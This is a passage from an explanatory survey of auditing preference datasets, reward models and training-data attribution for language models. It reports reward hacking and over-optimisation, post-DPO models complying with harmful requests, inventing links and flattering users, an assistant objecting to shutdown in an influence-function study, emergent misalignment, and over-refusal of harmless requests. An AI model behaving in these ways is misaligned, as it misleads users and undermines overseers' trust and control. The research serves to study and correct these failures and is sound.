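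Their sparse autoencoder works on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, so the features are concepts the model already represents before preference training begins. Many of the roughly 65,000 features were very narrow, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.

A cluster's score for each pair of answers is the average of its features' scores. A feature scores +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. If 8 of a cluster's 20 features score +1 and 2 score −1, the cluster's score is (8 − 2) / 20, or 0.3.

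Bhalla and colleagues then looked for parts of the dataset where a cluster's score was unusual. They sorted the pairs into 512 groups according to which concepts appeared in either answer, without using the labels, and compared each group's average score with the average elsewhere. Comparing it with zero would have been misleading because if chosen answers are longer throughout the dataset, for instance, most features will appear in them more often. They also split the data in half and kept only effects that had the same direction in both halves.

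A second analysis starts from the prompts. Frequent refusals among chosen answers may be desirable for dangerous requests but harmful for innocent ones, and averaging over all prompts combines the two cases. Bhalla and colleagues therefore selected the pairs whose prompts most strongly expressed a given concept, and tested whether their chosen and rejected answers differed in ways not seen in other pairs.

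To check the predictions, the researchers sampled answers to Dolci's prompts from the model before and after DPO, and measured how much each cluster's activity had changed. In the first analysis, a straight line fitted to the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). In the analysis by prompt, R² was only 0.58, probably partly because many prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

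The 0.9 figure is impressive, but it comes from a narrow test. The test covered clusters of features rather than behaviours a user would recognise, and it used one model answering prompts from the dataset it was trained on, where some match was likely. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post by Goodfire, the company behind the research, describes the result more broadly, as predicting which behaviours training will amplify or suppress. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this broader reading because it sells tools of this kind through a platform called Silico.

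Bhalla and colleagues also tested specific behaviours that the analysis had flagged, the clearest of which was weaker refusals. Some chosen answers in Dolci went along with harmful requests set in a fictional world, while the rejected answers declined. After DPO, the Llama model complied with more harmful requests on standard safety tests, and so did two Olmo models trained on the same pairs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Tulu 3's preference data did too. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the effect may be a general decline in refusing.

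Another cluster involved requests for resources on sensitive topics. The trained model included many more links in its answers, and nearly all the links the researchers inspected were invented. Goodfire suggests that the model had learned what looks helpful to a rater. That explanation fits Dolci poorly, because many of its chosen answers were simply those from the larger of two models, which may just have included more links.

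The third finding was that after DPO, the model praised users' pseudo-profound or nonsensical ideas about physics, while the earlier version had replied neutrally. General tests of sycophancy showed little change, partly because the model was already quite sycophantic. An investigator who relied on those tests would have concluded that the preference data had almost no effect on flattery.

The search also found a cluster that nobody would have thought to look for, fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen answers contained the scene, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories more readily. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of the same kind of story in the supervised fine-tuning data, so the preference pairs had probably strengthened a tendency that began earlier.

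The researchers chose these cases because they were striking, so they do not show how often a flagged cluster leads to a visible change. For rare, prompt-specific behaviours, the R² of 0.58 is a better guide.

### Why these analyses can mislead

Correlated features are the most common problem. Movva and colleagues' main regressions control only for length, so their estimates resemble selection differentials. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs lost 48 points, and answers without an outline or letter template lost 35. These results could reflect two preferences or a single dislike of unstructured text, and a joint regression would help to distinguish them.

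Some features are also hard to describe. In a typical dataset, the descriptions of about 12 of the 32 features failed the check, and Movva and colleagues left those features out of the later analysis. A reward model can still learn from a difference that nobody can describe. Even the descriptions that passed may be loose, because with 300 pairs and the researchers' significance threshold, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass.

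The features miss much more in some datasets than in others. In Chatbot Arena, they predicted votes almost as well as a reward model did, with scores of 0.700 and 0.716. In HH-RLHF, the scores were 0.587 and 0.789, so the features missed most of what the reward model had learned. This may be partly because the method uses only the answers, and the same answer can suit one prompt but not another.

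Finally, a feature can predict raters' choices without causing them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, probably because they strayed from the question. One user asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Another wanted help building a website and got advice about renewable-powered hosting. Hostility to the subject is a less likely explanation, because about three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

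A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to users who ask about it. An investigator who edits answers to test for this should use both prompts where sustainability is relevant and prompts where it is not.

A dataset may be unsafe even if these methods find nothing alarming in it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

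## Auditing the reward model

Developers fit a reward model to answers that raters compared, but during reinforcement learning it scores answers that no rater saw, and the policy learns from those scores. The scores depend on how the reward model generalises from the rated pairs, which depends partly on the language model they built it from. Two reward models can rank nearly every pair in a dataset the same way and still rank the policy's later answers differently. An investigator who has read the preference data therefore still has to test the reward model, and can do so in four ways.

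| Audit | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score two versions of an answer that differ in one trait | Whether the trait itself changes the score | The rewrite may change other traits too |
| Correlate scores with traits across many answers | Which traits high-scoring answers tend to have | Traits that occur together get credit for each other's effects |
| Search for the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs | Preferences that nobody thought to test | A complete search is possible only for very short outputs |
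| Inspect internal features | Which concepts the score depends on | Unwanted concepts may overlap with useful ones |

### Scoring pairs that differ in one trait

Suppose an investigator suspects that a reward model favours compliments. An answer written as a plain paragraph scores 1.0. The investigator asks a language model to add a compliment to the user, and the language model also turns the paragraph into a bulleted list. The new version scores 1.8. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.8 would multiply the answer's odds by nearly 3,000. When the investigator deletes the compliment by hand and keeps the bullets, the score rises to 1.9. The bullets added 0.9 and the compliment subtracted 0.1, so the compliment by itself would cut the answer's odds by almost two-thirds.

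*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) automated this correction by rewriting each answer twice. A language model adds the trait, then removes it from its own rewrite, and the investigator compares those two versions. Any side change the model makes in both passes appears in both versions, so it cancels out. To test the method, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only how each review began. GPT-4o fixed the typos as well. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when the first rewrite removed the opening vowel, and stayed at −5.6 when the second restored it. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero.

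The method fails if the language model's unintended changes depend on whether it is adding or removing the trait. If it adds bullets when it adds a compliment and removes them when it removes one, the compliment's measured effect still includes the effect of the bullets. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem for simple traits by using fixed rules that delete one thing, such as a closing summary or a disclaimer, and leave every other word unchanged.

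In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to test preferences for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait they made 100 pairs and had three people judge each pair. They tested four reward models trained on one public collection, Skywork, and three chat models acting as judges. The models favoured the list-formatted version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The reward models favoured sycophancy about as often as people did, but the chat models chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

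The Skywork data may explain some of this, since raters had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. The reward models could favour structured answers 89.5% of the time without exaggerating that preference. If raters choose the structured answer 65.5% of the time in every pair, a perfectly fitted reward model will score it 0.64 higher every time, and so favour it in 100% of pairs. An investigator should therefore record the size of each score difference as well as its direction. Some of the rewrites also changed more than one trait. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for jargon, the technical version is longer and makes extra claims.

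Questions with known answers give a clearer standard. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a major benchmark. Expressing uncertainty before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model had previously got right, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

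### Correlating scores with traits

Correlations are easy to calculate because they use existing answers, but they can be misleading. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the current reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, tended to give longer answers higher scores across a benchmark (a correlation of 0.27). But when they held correctness fixed on school mathematics problems, it was among the models that penalised wordiness, and so more often ranked a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Longer answers in the benchmark may have been better in other ways, or may have belonged to prompts whose answers generally score highly.

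Training compares answers to the same prompt, so correlations within each prompt are more relevant than correlations across prompts. With 64 candidate answers per prompt, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10 across the five reward models. Reber and colleagues found much larger length effects with raw averages than with double rewriting, and they suggest that much of the reported length bias comes from naive measurement. Some of the bias is real, though, since an older reward model in Fein and colleagues' study clearly favoured wordy answers. The direction of the bias varies between reward models, so an investigator has to test the one the developers used.

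Correlations can still identify candidates for closer study. To measure how closely an answer matched a language model's style, Fein and colleagues calculated how much more probable the answer was under that model than under a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and reward was about 0.1 on average, but 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for some language models. A reward model may therefore favour a particular language model's style, although some of those models may simply write better answers.

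### Searching for the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs

An auditor can score every possible answer to a question if answers are limited to one token. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scoring every token in each reward model's vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom".

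The new study tested ten leading reward models built on Gemma or Llama. It used 54 prompts, half asking for the best of something (positive) and half for the worst (negative). It measured values with lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. One list covers *agency*, the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "ability"), and *communion*, the forming of relationships ("love", "family"). On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, as they should if the scores reflect values rather than a general tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared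 with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

A second word list covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The two model families differed on all five with positive prompts, but only the difference in care clearly reversed with negative prompts. Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher whether the prompt asked for the best or the worst, so those results are weaker evidence about values.

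Christian and colleagues traced the agency and communion difference to the underlying language models. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to 82 of the words, both as chat assistants and as base models. The researchers also treated the difference between the two assistants as a reward, using the log ratio that appears in DPO. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a token and q is the probability that Llama gives it, the raw reward is log(q/p). Tokens that neither model would ever produce can dominate this measure. For example, probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion give a log ratio of 6.9. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average probability:

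½(p + q) × log(q/p)

Of about 85,500 tokens scored on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants, and the gap generally grew with model size. DPO leaves no separate reward model to test, but an investigator could use the same measure to compare a model before and after DPO.

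The controlled runs are the strongest evidence that the bias comes from the base model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the same Llama and Gemma assistants, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. With subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, the gap shrank as the amount of data grew, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The choice of dataset had little effect on the gap.

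That figure applies only to these two models and two values. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's training method was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities and may have preserved the bias too. Christian and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights, so full fine-tuning might need less data. They also did not train a chatbot against any of these reward models, so the study does not show how much of the bias would reach users.

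### Inspecting internal features

A reward model's internal activations can reveal concepts that affect its scores. *SAFER* (2025) runs a sparse autoencoder on a reward model while it processes chosen and rejected answers about safety, selects the features that differ most between the two, and has GPT-4o rate how relevant each feature is to safety. But a feature can differ between chosen and rejected answers without affecting the score, so the investigator has to change the feature and score the answer again to see whether the score changes.

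Training a new autoencoder for every reward model takes a lot of compute. *SteerRM* (2026) instead uses autoencoders that other researchers trained on the base model, with about 131,000 features per layer, and tests how well they preserve the reward model's behaviour. This works only if preference training left most of the base model's features intact.

A probe is simpler, because it looks for just one concept. Fein and colleagues subtracted the average activation for concise answers from the average for wordy ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. If h is the final activation for an answer, its reward is w · h plus a constant, where w holds the weights of the reward model's last layer. Removing the direction replaces h with h − (p · h)p, which lowers the reward by

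(p · h) × (w · p)

If a wordy answer has p · h = 3 and w · p = 0.2, wordiness adds 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to its reward. In the older reward model, removing the direction p cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same method did not work for sycophancy. A model should agree with a user who is right, but Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm.

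Similar methods can test what the policy learned from its reward. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained small models on a reward that added up published positivity ratings for words. They then estimated each word's reward from the trained model's activations and compared the estimates with the ratings.

### Over-optimisation

Even a fairly accurate reward model can become a poor guide if training optimises against it hard enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the standard account in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and called its score the *gold* reward. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller *proxy* reward models on the labels,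 and optimised answers against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell.

They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold reward followed

R = d(a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

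R = d(a − b × log d)

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to each reward model. In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the gold reward is 1.25. By d = 5 the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with half the gold reward's variance, two-thirds of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold reward, which keeps rising. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better within that data, but the policy can keep lengthening its answers after the extra text stops helping. *Chasing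 the Tail* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that errors among the highest-scoring answers cause most of the damage. An investigator should therefore audit the reward model on answers the policy gives late in training as well as on ordinary ones.

Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

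More preference data helps too, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gold reward that any method can gain, which grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this closely. When data is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by only about 12%. Allowing K to grow well beyond log M gives the policy more room to exploit errors without raising the limit.

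The gold reward may level off instead of falling. Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama policies against small reward models for 600 steps. They used a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had mostly left out. Quality, as measured by two larger reward models, rose and then stayed roughly flat. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in quality.

Two reward models that are equally accurate on preference pairs can train policies to behave very differently. Wang and colleagues compared two such models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, that had learned from the same pool of pairs. They asked the trained policies about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details in 97–100% of cases, up from 83–95% before this training. Those trained against the Llama-based one did so in only 17–30%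 of cases, but they also left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10–21%. The base model may not be the only cause of the difference, because the Qwen-based reward model needed far fewer pairs to reach the same accuracy.

Sycophancy, by contrast, barely changed. Neither reward model scored answers much higher or lower for adopting a user's wrong suggestion, so the rewards did little to encourage or discourage such answers during training.

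### When developers add several rewards together

Developers often add several rewards together, as OpenAI did when it included users' clicks in GPT-4o's training. The answer with the highest total can then be the one with the lowest main reward. The table below gives invented scores for three possible replies to a user who shares a weak business plan. The last three columns show the main reward and the click reward added together with different weights.

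| Reply | Main reward | Click reward | Total, weight 0 | Total, weight 0.3 | Total, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | 2.0 | 0.2 | **2.00** | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| Criticism with a warm opening | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.90 | **2.08** | 2.20 |
| Flattery | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 2.07 | **2.25** |

Flattery gets a higher total reward than blunt criticism once the weight on the click reward exceeds about 0.29, which is the difference in main reward (0.2) divided by the difference in click reward (0.7). If the three replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, flattery ends up at 9% of replies with no click reward and 55% with a weight of 0.5.

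A reward signal with a small weight can determine which answers training favors if the main reward barely separates the best ones. This becomes more likely as training leads most answers to score well on the main reward. To find out which reward has the most influence, an investigator should compare how much each one varies, after weighting, among answers to the same prompt.

The highest reward can also go to a rare answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant score. Of three answers, the worst gets the highest reward, though it makes up only 2% of the starting model's output. Comparing only the two common answers would miss this, because the better of them gets the higher reward.

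Penalties work in the same way as added rewards. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Runs without the penalty showed neither change, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues argue that blocking one way to raise the reward pushes training towards others. The penalty may also have discouraged caveats directly, which is a simpler explanation, because caveats make answers longer. At the lower of the two penalties tested, a 20-token caveat lowered the reward by 0.8 units.

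Testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers can miss this kind of failure. The correction may remove the link between reward and length in those answers, but optimisation may then shift the policy towards answers where the correction has other effects. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated only on the fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces one bias with another, even if the investigator knows the true reward of every answer in the set. They recommend optimising at least two starting models against the corrected reward, then sampling answers from each and measuring correctness, confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

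## Tracing a behaviour to individual training examples

Reading a preference dataset or auditing a reward model shows which traits training tends to favour. *Training data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour, so that an investigator can remove or correct the examples that taught it. Most methods score and rank every example. To test a ranking, the investigator removes the top examples, retrains the model, and checks whether the behaviour declines more than it does after removing the same number of examples at random.

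### The counterfactual

The usual target is a comparison with a training run that never happened. Let f be a measure of the behaviour, such as the average log probability that a model gives to a set of flattering answers. The contribution of a training example z is then

f(model trained on all the data) − f(model trained on all the data except z)

Directly calculating the effect of removing each example takes one extra training run per example, which is impossible for a large dataset. The results would also be noisy, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give this noise as one reason to question whether this effect is the right thing to measure. Another reason is that removing one example at a time can miss the effect of a group. If a dataset contains ten near-copies of an answer, removing any one of them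 may change nothing, although removing all ten would.

### Influence functions

*Influence functions*, which come from statistics, estimate the counterfactual without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled them up to models with 52 billion parameters. The derivation starts by giving example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

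average loss over all examples + ε L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and L(z, θ) is the loss on z. As ε moves away from zero, the best weights shift at a rate of −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). The behaviour therefore changes at a rate of

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

∇L is the gradient of the loss on z, and ∇f is the gradient of the behaviour. H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Removing z from a training set of N examples corresponds to ε = −1/N, so it should change f by about −I(z)/N.

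The Hessian accounts for how tightly the rest of the data constrain each weight. Suppose a model has only two weights and the behaviour increases equally with both, so ∇f is (1, 1). The loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second. Example A has a loss gradient of (−3, 0) and example B has one of (0, −1). Without the Hessian, A scores 3 and B scores 1. Including it divides each score by the curvature along the relevant weight, so A scores 3/10, or 0.3, and B scores 1/0.5, or 2. A has the larger gradient, but it affects a weight that the other examples keep almost fixed. With 1,000 examples, removing B should lower f by about 0.002.

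For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this means inverting two matrices with about 4,000 rows each instead of one with 16 million. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each direction that the two matrices define.

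Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining texts that most influenced an answer in which an assistant objected to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top texts shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Influence was usually spread over many texts, which suggests that typical behaviours do not come from memorising a handful of them.

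The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. Developers usually stop training earlier, and many sets of weights may fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant to the curvature in every direction. These changes make the calculation possible, but the score now predicts the effect of a small adjustment that keeps the model close to its current weights and outputs. They expect the score to miss larger changes, such as a reorganisation of the model's internal representations during training.

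Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small models whose training data they controlled. They trained one model with the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, such as reflexives like "himself", and one without any of them, to confirm that those sentences had taught it. On average, the examples that influence functions ranked highly were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern itself. So even if the top-ranked examples show no trace of a behaviour, the ranking may still be right.

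### Cheaper ways to score examples

The simplest shortcut is to leave out the Hessian and compare gradients directly. *LESS* (2024) does this at several checkpoints saved during training. As *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) sets out, its score for a training example z and an example q of the behaviour is

Σ ηₜ cos(∇L(q, θₜ), Γ(z, θₜ))

where the sum runs over checkpoints t, ηₜ is the learning rate, and Γ is the update that the Adam optimizer would make after seeing z. The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. To save memory, LESS trains only a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of weights added to the model, and compresses the gradients. Its stored gradients took up 17.7 GB in the original experiments.

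Other methods use the model's activations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that weight gradients spread the effect of an example too thinly across billions of numbers. They describe each example by the activations at the end of its prompt and the direction in which changing the activations at the start of the answer would make that answer more likely. In a test of how well methods find planted harmful examples, this method came close to a perfect score of 1 on three models, while LESS scored 0.59 to 0.73 and influence functions scored 0.09 to 0.22. However, a method can find the planted examples by recognising harmful text, without estimating how much each example affected the model.

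A probe can be simpler still. Let v be a direction in the model's activations that represents a behaviour, and let a(x, y) be the average activations for prompt x and answer y. The *vector filter* scores a training example as

v · a(x, y)

and the *projection difference* scores it as

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where y′ is the answer the model would have given before training. If a model already flatters everyone, a flattering example scores high on the vector filter but near zero on the projection difference, because it has little left to teach.

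Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) connected probes to influence functions in *Concept Influence*. Their method keeps the influence formula but sets f to the strength of the direction v on a test prompt, instead of the loss on one particular answer. This helps because much of a single answer can be unrelated to the behaviour. For example, one test answer encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Standard influence functions linked it to training text about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence linked it to text about criminality and conspiracy theories. Kowal and colleagues also showed that the formula approximately reduces to the projection difference if the Hessian and the terms linking activations to weights are left out.

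They tested these methods by filtering datasets that mixed ordinary examples with harmful or mistaken ones, then retraining. Concept Influence did best. The probe methods were competitive when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely when they did not. This happened, for example, when mistakes in school mathematics made a model malicious in conversation. But on a real dataset of assistant conversations, the vector filter gave the best result. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on everything, and reduced a harmfulness score from about 2.3 to 0.8.

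Finally, a judge model can read every example and score it against a description of the behaviour. This requires no access to the trained model's weights, but the judge can only score what is apparent from the text.

The table compares costs using Kowal and colleagues' timings and figures from *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire's study of OLMo 2 (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026).

| Method | What determines an example's score | Reported cost |
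|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | How strongly the training answer shows the concept | 57 seconds per 1,000 examples |
| Projection difference | How much more it shows the concept than the model's own answer | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples |
| Influence functions | Estimated effect on the loss for a test answer | 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples, plus the Hessian |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on the strength of a concept | 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, plus the Hessian |
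| Probe for preference pairs | Whether chosen and rejected answers differ in the same way as the behaviour | About $30 for 378,000 pairs |
| LESS, adapted to DPO | Similarity of gradients | About $320 for 378,000 pairs |
| Judge model | The judge's reading of the text | About $500 for 378,000 pairs |

These methods can rank the same examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or text embeddings, agreed moderately well about which of two examples mattered more, but methods that used different kinds mostly agreed little better than chance. A ranking is therefore a hypothesis that still has to be tested by removing the examples and retraining the model.

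### OLMo 2: weaker refusals after preference training

Xiao and Aranguri compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO and found that the later checkpoint complied with some harmful requests that the earlier one had refused. Nobody had planted this behaviour in the data, so it is a more realistic test of tracing methods than most.

They collected 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints differed in this way. For each prompt, they passed both answers through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the refusal's activations from the harmful answer's. They averaged these differences to get a probe. Adding the probe to the earlier checkpoint's activations made that model comply too, which is good evidence that this direction affects the behaviour. They then subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's for every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference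 matched the probe.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse, so the dataset encouraged both compliance and refusal. The GPT-4o scores behind these labels did not directly measure harm, which may be why compliant answers were often chosen.

Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways, repeated DPO each time, and tested the models on 120 prompts from real conversations.

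| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Drop every pair with an answer from four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Removing 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour less when the judge or LESS chose them than when the probe did. In the smallest removal tested, though, both did better than the probe. Swapping labels slightly lowered the model's score in school mathematics, and both removing pairs and swapping labels made it refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

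The 84% figure is not directly comparable with the others. If the 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four of them would remove about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 140,000. Xiao and Aranguri also tried four ways of choosing which models to drop, each of which picked a different four, and 84% was the best result. The results for individual pairs are stronger evidence that the probe had found the right data. They show that about 8% of the dataset was responsible for most of this change in behaviour.

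### OLMo 3: habits that survived filtering

Rosser, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried a similar approach on supervised fine-tuning and mostly failed. They started from the mid-trained OLMo 3 7B and picked seven behaviours that seemed to increase during fine-tuning, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning politically liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the training examples for each behaviour using a probe, a judge, EK-FAC and an activation-based method, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

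Removing the top-ranked 10% of training examples rarely reduced a behaviour more than removing 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Filtering with one probe appeared to reduce references to ethical theories, but that run produced a poor assistant that scored low on every behaviour. Even deleting all the bold markers from the training data did not lower the share of answers with bold text.

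The methods could still find harmful data when it was easy to recognise. As a positive control, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Rosser and Lee then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
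|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation-based method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| By the true labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The control rules out a simple software failure, but it was a much easier test. A judge can tell risky financial advice from ordinary conversation by reading it, whereas the cause of a general habit may not be visible in any single example.

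A second experiment suggests that most of the habits did not depend on any small set of examples. Rosser and Lee trained the same mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and most of the habits still appeared. Bold text and validation of feelings were less prominent, and refusal did not increase. When the researchers added back the examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned.

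Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that mid-training had already taught the model to act as an assistant, including many of these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning data would bring this out. When they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," it became more like the fine-tuned model on every behaviour except refusal, and matched it on some. When they fine-tuned a checkpoint from before mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better. Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out that fine-tuning teaches the habits through weak signals spread across all the data.

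The experiment's small scale also limits what we can conclude about the published OLMo 3. To save computing time, Rosser and Lee trained only a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the fine-tuning data. Their model gave usable answers in the role of an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published one. Some of the measured changes in habits may therefore reflect how often the model gave a usable answer. Longer training on the full dataset might also teach habits that the small run only brought out.

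### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that filtering can change refusal, so they conflict less than their headline results suggest. Refusal was the exception among the behaviours Rosser and Lee tried to change in OLMo 3, and the behaviour Xiao and Aranguri studied in OLMo 2 was a failure to refuse. If Xiao and Aranguri had studied bold text, they might have had no more success than Rosser and Lee.

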